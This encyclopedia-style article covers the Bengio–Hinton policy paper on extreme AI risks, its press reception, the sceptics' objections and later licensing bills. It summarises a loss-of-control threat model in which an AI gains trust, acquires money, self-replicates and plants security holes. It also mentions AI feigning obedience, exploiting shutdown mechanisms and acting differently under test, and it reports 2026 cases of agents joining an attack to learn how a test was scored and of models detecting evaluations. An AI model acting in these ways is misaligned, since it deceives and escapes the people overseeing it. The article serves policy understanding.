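# "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress": Reception and Policy Influence

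## What did the paper propose, and how was it received in the press and at the AI summits?

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is a short policy paper on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, which 25 researchers published in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024. The first two names on it are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientists who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Bengio, Hinton and 22 colleagues had released a first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, on 24 October 2023. Each version appeared just before an international summit on AI safety, the first before the meeting at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023 and the second a day before the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024.

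Much of the attention went to the list of authors. It includes a third Turing Award winner, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, as well as the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Jan Brauner of Oxford and Sören Mindermann of Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, are listed last, with a note that they contributed equally. Four of the original 24 worked at Chinese universities. One co-author, commenting on a copy of the paper posted to a forum, was proud that Western and Chinese academics had written it "with no participation from industry". Every affiliation on the October list is a university, a research institute or a think tank, but the claim is slightly too strong because Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley was also president and chief scientist of the robotics company Covariant.

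### The argument

Bengio and colleagues begin with the speed of AI progress. In 2019, the language model GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, AI systems could write software and produce photorealistic images on demand. Technology companies had the cash to scale up their largest training runs by a further factor of 100 to 1,000, and AI assistants had begun to speed up the programming and data collection used to build the next systems. The authors see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. They conclude only that society must take seriously the possibility that general-purpose systems will outperform people in many critical domains "within this decade or the next". Their argument depends on this possibility being real and preparation being slow, not on a specific date. They point out that climate change took decades to acknowledge and confront.

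The paper then describes three kinds of extreme risk. The first is large-scale social harm, such as greater injustice and a weaker shared sense of what is true. The second is malicious use, by criminals and terrorists or by powerful actors who want automated warfare, mass manipulation or pervasive surveillance. The third is an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems. The paper discusses this risk at the greatest length and describes two ways it could happen.

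On one route, an AI system pursues an undesirable goal. Someone may have given it that goal deliberately, or its developers may have done so by accident, since no one knows how to reliably align AI behaviour with complex values. Such a system could win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers like a computer worm, and plant security holes in the code it writes for others. On the other route, AI systems become cheaper and faster than human workers, and organisations that keep paying people to check AI decisions lose out to rivals that don't. Companies, governments and militaries then hand over one role after another to AI. This second route relies mostly on ordinary competition, so a reader can accept it even if the first seems speculative. In the worst case, the authors write, unchecked AI could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

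Two further claims turn this from a warning into a policy argument. Safety research lags behind, and Bengio and colleagues name problems that more capable AI will not necessarily solve:

- Capable systems can exploit weak oversight, for instance by giving false but convincing answers.
- They behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.
- Researchers can't yet read their inner workings.
- Tests miss abilities that surface only after release.
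- Future systems might feign obedience or exploit flaws in the mechanisms for shutting them down.

Institutions also lag behind AI's progress. Medicines, finance and nuclear power have regulators with real authority, but AI had nothing comparable in October 2023. The authors argue that without such a regulator, a company can take the profits of AI and leave the damage to everyone else, like a factory that saves money by discharging its waste into a river. They also anticipate the objection that talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms such as discrimination, and reply that present and future risks often share mechanisms and solutions.

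### The proposals

The October 2023 version contains these requests:

- Major tech companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Governments should create national institutions with technical expertise and the authority to act fast, and these should also help to bring about international agreements.
- Regulators should spare academic research and small, predictable models, and concentrate on frontier AI, the few most capable systems at a given time.
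- Regulators should require model registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and should monitor model development and supercomputer use.
- Regulators should be able to test advanced systems before release for dangerous abilities, such as self-replication, hacking, or making pandemic pathogens widely accessible.
- National and international safety standards should depend on what a model can do.
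- Developers and owners of frontier AI should answer in law for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
- For exceptionally capable future systems, governments must be prepared to license development, pause it, control access and demand security that can withstand state-level hackers, until adequate protections are ready.
- Until regulation arrives, companies should publish if-then commitments, which name the safety measures they will take if they find specific dangerous capabilities.

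Few of these ideas were new. TIME reported on the day of release that the recommendations "do not break new ground" and closely matched the most popular policies in a survey of experts that May. The paper cites a proposal from earlier in 2023 for a national registry of large AI models, written by one of its authors, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two people from outside the group. The paper added its authors' standing to the proposals. Its influence is hard to trace because a government that later adopted a registry or a testing regime could have taken the idea from many places.

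A longer policy supplement came out with the paper. According to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations*, a report in the Canadian technology press, it called for oversight of "frontier AI models", meaning highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Its proposals included licensing, a registry, whistleblower protections, and the power to audit AI development and pause it. The audit power goes beyond the wording of the main text, as does the emphasis on jobs. In a notice titled *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, quotes a passage in connection with the supplement that puts "rapid job displacement" first among the coming risks. The main text mentions AI undercutting human workers only as a reason organisations might give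 up control.

### The coverage in October 2023

In the Reuters story *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries*, Mukherjee (2023) led with the one-third share and called the text a "letter" with "signatories". VOA's copy of the story, *Governments, Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Top Researchers Say*, uses "paper" and "written by" instead. TIME also mistakenly called the paper a letter, but corrected this the same day. BetaKit and The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) kept "letter".

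The paper differed from the 1,000-signature appeals that were by then familiar. In March 2023 an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May a one-sentence statement had put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Next Web opened its coverage by remarking that such letters were "amassing". Abbeel had signed neither the letter nor the statement, and told TIME that the new text's cautiously optimistic tone suited him better. Russell told TIME that governments had accepted that the risks were real and were asking what to do, and that the paper was an answer.

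Both copies of the Reuters story also quote a sentence about liability that does not appear in the paper's main text. According to the quotation, governments should make companies "legally liable" for foreseeable and preventable harms, while the paper says regulators should hold developers and owners "legally accountable". The meaning is close, and the quoted sentence may come from material released with the paper.

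The press reported the licensing proposal less accurately. The authors had attached three conditions to it: it applied only to exceptionally capable future systems, governments had to be *prepared* to use it, and it would last until adequate protections were ready. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported two of the three. *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now to Avoid 'Societal-Scale' Damage*, in the progressive American outlet Common Dreams, came closest to the original.

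| Outlet | Main emphasis | What became of the licensing proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VOA (Reuters) | One-third share, then liability | Absent |
| The Next Web | Loss of control | Absent |
| TIME | Government action on extreme risks | Limited to exceptionally capable models, but reported as a plain requirement to seek a licence |
| VentureBeat | One-third share and the list of proposals | "Must be prepared to license" survives, but for "certain AI development" |
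| BetaKit | One-third share and the Canadian authors | Listed from the supplement, with no conditions |
| Common Dreams | Society-wide damage | Quoted with all its conditions |

TIME also reported a warning from some developers and commentators that licensing would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork. Bengio called this "completely false", because the burden would fall only on companies building the largest and most capable models. His reply depends on that narrow scope, and a reader who took the proposal to be a general licence for AI would have had good reason to side with the critics. Even with the narrow scope, the proposal protects small firms that stay away from the frontier but does less for a new company that wants to reach it.

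BetaKit and The Next Web also described the one-third share as a third of companies' R&D, instead of a third of their *AI* R&D as in the paper. The difference could be very large for a company that also designs phones or runs warehouses. These reports included little about disagreement among scientists. VentureBeat was an exception, and noted that Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thought the risks did not call for such urgent measures.

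### Bletchley

The paper came out eight days before the summit, which was well timed for press coverage but late to influence drafting. Three days after the paper, on 27 October, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which set out nine practices for AI companies. Under the first, "responsible capability scaling", a company assesses risks, fixes thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each threshold, and is ready to pause if the safeguards are not in place. This is very nearly the kind of if-then commitment the paper proposed. However, officials are unlikely to have produced a nine-part document in three days, and they presented it as building on existing approaches. Both texts probably drew on ideas that AI companies and policy researchers were already discussing.

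By 24 October the White House had also obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI developers, as TIME noted, and Common Dreams reported that President Biden was about to issue an executive order on AI.

At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union backed a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, credits the UK government with leading its launch. Bengio led the report, and he is its link to the paper, since the October version did not propose an international scientific assessment. VentureBeat reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and others had proposed one modelled on the UN's climate panel the week before the paper came out.

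The Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of the governments at the summit, is a short diplomatic text that cites no research papers, so the absence of a citation to this one means little.

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Bengio also argued for a stronger requirement than the paper's main text did. He told The Logic, a Canadian business publication, that companies should have to demonstrate to independent scientists working for the government that their products are safe, rather than leaving authorities to look for misuse. To get a licence, he said, "you have to show that your system is OK". Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, did not rule out licensing but wanted to see whether allies adopted it.

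### What changed in the Science version

That argument led to the largest change in the Science version. Under the October proposal, regulators would examine advanced systems for dangerous abilities. The Science version puts the burden of proof on developers, who must provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are within acceptable limits. When evidence is thin, a regulator whose tests find nothing has no obvious ground to object under the October scheme, but under the later one a developer who can't show that a system is safe has not met the requirement, even if the tests find nothing.

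The second addition deals with timing. The October version called for capability-based standards but did not explain how rules would keep up if capabilities jumped. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), the press release for the Science version, describes policies that "automatically trigger" when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements take effect without a new political decision if AI advances quickly, and relax if progress slows. This lets people who disagree about the pace of progress support the same law, though it shifts much of the dispute to which milestones to use and who decides that a system has reached one.

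The revised paper kept licensing for exceptionally capable future systems, supercomputer monitoring, liability, if-then commitments and the one-third share. It slightly expanded the list of emergency powers, adding that governments should be ready to restrict the autonomy of such systems in key societal roles, and to halt their deployment as well as their development. The authors also added an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. This supports their claim that safety research is small, but it counts papers, so it can't be compared directly with the one-third share, which concerns funding. Trevor Darrell, a computer vision specialist, joined as the 25th author, and "extreme" was added to the title.

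### Seoul and the second round of coverage

The Oxford press release explicitly linked the Science version to the Seoul summit. World leaders had promised at Bletchley to govern AI responsibly, but the authors thought they had done too little since. Philip Torr, an Oxford co-author, said it was time "to go from vague proposals to concrete commitments". Publication one day before the summit could add to public pressure, but it could hardly change texts that delegations had already been negotiating. Those delegations had been able to read the October version for nearly seven months, but it did not include safety cases or automatic triggers.

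The release contrasted the $10 million annual budget of the US AI Safety Institute, the new government body for testing AI models, with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion, which is 670 times as much. The comparison shows how little the United States was spending, but it doesn't establish how much the country should spend. The FDA regulates food, medicines and medical devices nationwide and has legal powers to do so, whereas the institute was a few months old and could not order a company to do anything.

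The University of Oxford's press release quoted Russell as saying that AI systems "are not toys" and that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies, reusing remarks that had run in the press in October. The release also described the article as the first time such a large, international group had agreed on priorities for policymakers, although nearly the same group had done so seven months earlier. A version the university posted the next day attributes a passage about spaceflight and nuclear weapons to Brauner, while the original release attributes it to another co-author, Jeff Clune.

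The one-third share is not among the release's four main recommendations and appears only in quotations from Hadfield. Drawing on the Science version, CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, still reported that the authors wanted tech businesses and public funders to allocate at least a third of "their budgets" to the risks. Taken literally, that would mean at least a third of all their spending.

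## What did researchers sceptical of extreme AI risk object to?

Few researchers replied to the paper itself. *Science* seems to have published no critical letter about it. Scimex, an Australian service for science journalists, presented the *Science* version on a page titled *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, which carries the publisher's press release but no comment from outside experts. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already shared the authors' worries, the post *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* recommended the article as one of the best short explanations of AI risk, and nobody there argued with it.

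The sceptics mostly argued against the wider position that the paper represents. In the week after the October version came out, VentureBeat described a public quarrel between Hinton and Bengio on one side and Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, on the other. They were answering one another's posts and interviews. LeCun's best-known attack appeared in the Financial Times on 19 October 2023, five days before the paper. Such criticisms apply to the paper only where Bengio and colleagues make the claim being criticised, and they don't make several of those claims.

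### Is the danger too speculative to act on?

LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he told the Financial Times that the idea of today's AI annihilating humanity was "preposterous". He argued that the systems of 2023 could not plan or truly reason, and that human-like AI would need several conceptual breakthroughs. He had no doubt that machines would eventually surpass people in most areas, but he saw no reason why intelligence should bring a desire to dominate. He also thought developers could give such machines something like a moral character.

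*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives a more detailed argument in response to the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing for its resources, hunting it or changing its environment, and that none of these applies to current AI. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only after someone had automated mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and robotics advances much more slowly than software. Each step towards this automation would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger and intervene. Richards and colleagues accept that extinction by a rogue AI is possible, but deny that it should be a global priority.

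The Noema essay's argument works better against extinction than against loss of control, which is what Bengio and colleagues mainly fear. AI doesn't have to hunt people or run its own mines for humans to lose control, because competition can drive companies and armies to hand decisions over to it. People would have many chances to stop, but could pass them up one at a time for what look like sound commercial reasons. Those chances also help only if somebody is watching and has the power to act. Incident reporting and automatic triggers would provide some of that oversight and power, so a reader persuaded by the essay has a reason to support those parts of the paper.

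In July 2024 Bengio replied to sceptics at length in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He agreed that the chatbots of the time reasoned and planned less well than people, but argued that nobody could rule out an early breakthrough and that laws and treaties take years or decades. Business Insider quoted him as saying that he and LeCun both found human-level AI plausible within a few years to a few decades. But LeCun trusted the future builders of such AI to make it safe, while Bengio wanted a method for controlling it before anyone built it.

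The Noema essay also compares concern about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell is infinitely bad. If a risk's importance is its probability multiplied by its harm, an infinitely harmful risk with any probability above zero outranks everything else. Bengio answers that the probability is not tiny and the harm need not be infinite. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put 5% on AI causing extinction-level harm. That estimate is high enough to avoid the problem in Pascal's wager, but it comes from a poll of opinions about an event without precedent, and Bengio himself says that such numbers can't drive policy alone.

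Some of the paper's narrower expectations can now be checked. The October version mentioned companies' work on more autonomous systems and the possibility that AI systems would feign obedience, exploit weak oversight or cooperate with one another. The Science version added that advanced systems might behave differently when tested.

The findings of 2026 fit these expectations fairly well. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. That episode does not fit LeCun's 2023 description of systems that can't plan. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models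 increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, records more signs than before that the model detected when it was being evaluated.

None of this is an irreversible loss of control. In October 2026 METR also reviewed the AI company Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or training. That favours the sceptics for now, but it is not reassuring for the longer term, since capability keeps rising.

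### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) traces this objection through the press. It cites Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher known for her work on biased systems, who in June 2023 called the extinction story a diversion by the same people investing heavily in AI companies. She also questioned the credibility of people who had gone from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. In April 2024, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute complained more mildly that the focus on extinction draws attention away from what matters now.

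Gebru's point about motive applies more to executives and investors than to the paper's authors, who were mostly academics. But the objection doesn't depend on bad motives. In the Noema essay, Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year, that funders must choose what to support, and that rules designed with superintelligence in mind may suit other problems badly. Limits on releasing open models, for example, might make AI companies harder to scrutinise and monopolies harder to prevent.

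Bengio and colleagues had replied in advance that this is "*not* a question of either/or", but their support for this was weak. They cited a TIME opinion piece that Brauner had co-written two months earlier for the claim that present and future risks share mechanisms, and a list of policy proposals from the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, for the shared benefits. Both sources show that a government *could* pursue the two aims together, but not that governments do.

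The best direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at Zurich. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. Each group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, except for a control group, which saw nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi cite the Science version of "Managing Extreme AI Risks" as their source for the "existential risk" narrative, so their experiments test something close to that paper's message, though not its text.

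The existential headlines did raise people's estimate of AI's capacity for catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of *immediate* harms was much less consistent:

| Study | Participants | Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause them up 0.18 on a five-point scale, statistically significant |
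| 2, May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of significance; likelihood up 0.36, not significant |
| 3, June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Small rises in capability, likelihood and impact, none significant after correction for multiple tests |

The fall in Study 2 is what the distraction argument predicts, but its P value after correction for multiple tests was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce the fall. People in every group there thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

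Hoes and Gilardi's findings are good evidence against the claim that frightening headlines crowd out the public's other worries, at least after one brief exposure. But Richards and colleagues were writing about laws, grants and regulators' attention, which Hoes and Gilardi did not measure. A legislator can remain just as concerned about biased hiring software and still spend the year on a frontier AI bill.

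Swoboda and colleagues come closer to addressing that institutional version, though they offer argument rather than new data. They divide the objection into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk, including more hype and investment, and more influence for technology executives. They find no evidence that such talk caused the increase in investment. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that rise, and probably for the growth in worry as well. The paper's point about causation is sound, although one co-author, Risto Uuk, has a stake in the outcome because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause in AI development.

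Some people asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because they thought it drew attention away from AI's present harms. He answered that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the sake of child labourers. The comparison is a little weak, because climate change and child labour mostly fall to different ministries and experts, whereas present and future AI harms compete for the attention of the same few officials. His stronger answer is that both camps want public oversight of AI companies, and their quarrel helps the companies that want none.

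### Would strict rules entrench the largest companies?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, developed this objection most fully. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) attacked the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* in July, three months before Bengio and colleagues published. The essay is still relevant to their paper because they cite that white paper in support of their own proposals.

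Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. Requiring models to be safe would therefore push developers to keep the full model private and sell access through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company would still have the full model, which is far more powerful than the service. This would hardly matter if AI stays modest, but if it becomes as powerful as the advocates of regulation fear, a few companies would hold more power than any state, and everyone else would have a strong motive to steal the model or train another. He concludes that governments should regulate *uses* of AI, especially in high-risk settings such as medicine, and leave development alone.

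Howard's objection is hard to answer with an appeal to caution because he is also describing a catastrophe. The argument that enormous stakes call for care supports his position as well as Bengio's.

Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", or bending the rules to suit the companies under regulation. None of the three is an author of the paper. Ng wrote that his greatest fear for AI was that overhyped risks would let lobbyists obtain rules that suppress open-source models, whose files anyone can download and modify. He had also accused big technology companies of lying about the risks. Business Insider reported that Hinton offered himself as a counterexample, since he had left Google so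 that he could speak freely. LeCun then softened his accusation, saying that some of these leaders were "genuinely worried" but wrong. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a commercial interest, since its strategy relied on giving its models away.

Keeping AI open had wide support. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* had 1,821 signatories, including LeCun, Ng, and staff at the open-model companies Mistral and Hugging Face. Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane and Joy Buolamwini, researchers best known for documenting AI's present harms, also signed. The signatories acknowledge that open models carry risks, but they argue that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

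Much of this criticism overlooks the narrow scope of the paper's proposals. Bengio and colleagues exempt small, predictable models and have in mind systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. Their liability rule covers only foreseeable, preventable harms from frontier AI. In April 2024, Howard complained in a comment reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2024) that liability for makers of general-purpose tools would leave only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" able to build them. He would be right about an unlimited liability rule, but under this one his concern applies only to companies at or near the frontier.

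A company that releases a frontier model openly can't control access to it afterwards, and access controls are among the powers the authors want governments to have ready. The October version doesn't discuss open models, which is odd given how much of that autumn's argument was about them. In TIME, Russell extended his sandwich-shop comparison, pointing out that tens of thousands of new cafés and restaurants open every year despite regulation. That shows newcomers can still enter a regulated market. But a licence for exceptionally capable AI would be something like a permit to cook better than every existing café, which no café owner needs.

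Bengio partly filled this gap in 2024. He thought that open models were plausibly still doing more good than harm to safety, because academics could study them. But nobody can repair an open model after release, and he wanted elected governments, not chief executives, to decide when the risk had grown too large. He also noted that training costs were rising so fast that few organisations would be able to build the most advanced systems, open or not. He accepted the danger of concentrated power but proposed a different remedy. AI companies would have to put independent scientists and members of civil society on their boards, and trusted outside researchers would get controlled access to the code. It is doubtful that such boards could restrain the kind of company Howard describes, and Bengio gives no example of one that has.

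### Should policy build resilience instead?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object less to the paper's warnings than to the kind of policy that tends to follow from them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while organisations slowly learn to use it. They would rather invest in resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, than limit powerful models to a few organisations. They argue that restricting models helps only if the restrictions hold, and that a country that has relied on them is very vulnerable when they fail. Better computer security is useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. Howard had made a similar case, arguing that securing every desktop DNA printer would be a big job, but a much smaller one than policing the world's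 computers.

The paper depends less on forecasts than this criticism implies. Bengio and colleagues write that they "do not know for certain" how AI will develop, and the automatic triggers they propose don't depend on a date. The Science version also lists resilience among its research priorities, including tools to defend against cyberattacks, biological threats and influence campaigns. But Bengio and colleagues doubt that resilience can be enough. They think that sufficiently capable systems will eventually get around the defences people build, and that defenders will then need AI they can trust, which nobody yet knows how to make.

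The two sides differ mainly on whether society could recover from the worst outcomes. Resilience works well when harms vary in size, because a society can learn from the small ones, but it gives much less protection against a first failure that is irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor think such failures are too unlikely for policy to revolve around them, a view that "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" does not share.

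Sceptics and researchers concerned about extreme AI risks now disagree less about practical measures. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) looks for agreement with AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. It supports transparency from developers, independent audits, government capacity to track AI, and measures to keep AI from controlling critical systems autonomously or improving itself unmonitored. Most of these measures are consistent with the *Science* article.

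The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's readership, but it doesn't show that its claims are wrong. Events have challenged their position more than this reply does. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and they call resilience the most neglected defence. Their view differs considerably from LeCun's 2023 position that the machines lack the basic abilities. It leaves open whether institutions will slow AI down or whether,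 as *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* warns, competition will push them to hand over control.

### Was it a "consensus paper"?

Bengio and colleagues call their text a "short consensus paper", and the University of Oxford called it an "expert consensus paper". In medicine, where the term is common, a consensus statement usually comes from a panel chosen to represent a field, with a stated procedure for handling disagreement. The October version describes no such panel or procedure, and the consensus it presents is among its co-authors.

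"Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" did not represent the views of all AI researchers. LeCun rejected its premise. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, three of the four people who wrote the Noema essay, were members of Mila, Bengio's own institute. The summary of the paper on Scimex opens with a reference to "a lack of consensus" about how to manage extreme risks. TIME described the paper's position more exactly, as the consensus view among AI policy researchers *concerned by extreme risks*.

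The label "consensus" is fair if it means that 25 people from several countries and disciplines could sign one list of policies. That was an achievement, but the authors could have said so without using a word that could lead policymakers to assume the field had settled the question. The international scientific report that Bengio was leading at the same time has a better claim to represent the field. It drew on more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and Bengio presented it as a record of how widely their views on AI risk differed.

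## Did governments adopt licensing and compute-linked oversight?

As of December 2026, no government appears to require a licence to develop frontier AI, but some have adopted oversight linked to computing power. The European Union and California have laws in force that place duties on developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computation, without requiring them to get permission first. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

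### How a licence would work

Most companies can build and sell a product without permission, and the authorities step in if it breaks a rule. Under licensing, a company needs a regulator's approval before it can start. For AI, the developer would apply for the license, and when it has to apply matters a good deal.

If a developer applies for a licence before training, there is no model to test. The regulator can only examine the plan: how large the training run is, what earlier models of the kind could do, how the company will protect the finished model from theft, and what would make the company stop. Refusal prevents the model from being trained. If the developer applies before release, the regulator can test the model, but refusal only keeps it off the market. The model remains on the company's servers, where employees can use it and a spy could copy it. American nuclear regulation has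 traditionally covered both stages, requiring a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems, such as autonomous systems that could circumvent human control. A country could meet this request without issuing any licences if it had the law, staff and tests in place. The paper doesn't specify what an applicant would have to show, or how an official would recognise an exceptionally capable system before it was trained. The second gap is serious because the paper lists predicting capabilities before training as an unsolved research problem.

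### Licensing before the paper

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate for something similar on 16 May 2023. He proposed "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities (AIwire, 2023), and an agency that could "take that license away" (The Christian Science Monitor, *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*, 2023). In July, the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* listed licences among the ways to enforce safety standards. Gillian Hadfield co-wrote both that paper and *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*.

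Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the Senate subcommittee that heard Altman, then took up the idea and announced a legislative framework on 8 September 2023. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) lists a licensing regime run by an independent body first among the framework's goals. The proposal was broader than anything in the paper. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), companies would have needed a licence to work on models like GPT-4, which was already on sale, and for face recognition and other "high risk" uses. Applicants would have had to test for harm before deployment and disclose failures afterwards. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observed that someone would first have to define the key elements of such a scheme.

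The framework came out more than six weeks before the October version of the paper, so it can't have drawn on that version. Bengio and Stuart Russell had both testified to the same subcommittee that July, and any influence they had on the framework more likely dates from then. Altman later changed his mind, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

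### The American bills

No licensing bill has passed Congress, but several would have given the government part of the power that a licensing authority has.

In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if it found insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The developer could request a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. This process would have been close to licensing at the release stage, but the bill barred the office from requiring tests for any risk outside those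 categories, including loss of control, which worried Bengio and colleagues most. The bill died two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which does cover loss of control, as well as "scheming behavior", meaning attempts by an AI system to deceive its operators. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" calls for outside auditors to have similarly deep access from the start of development. Under the bill, anyone who deployed an advanced model without taking part in the programme would be fined at least $1 million a day.

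The bill requires developers to submit their models to the tests but gives the department no power to stop a model that does badly in them. Licensing appears only among the standards that the department would recommend to Congress within 360 days. The bill also defines a loss-of-control scenario very loosely, to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, even a chatbot that answers in French when asked for Spanish.

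Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill uses the word "license" for inspectors, not developers. The government would license private verification organisations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors. Each of the biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. Hadfield had proposed government-licensed private regulators of this kind in 2019 with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. The bill resembles that proposal rather than the paper, which doesn't mention the idea.

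Another part of the bill is closer to the paper's proposals than anything else before Congress. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable on a new finding. The paper proposes much the same power but puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to justify the order at a hearing.

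In September 2026, Senate leaders of both parties were also negotiating a bill but had not published its text. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the bill would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

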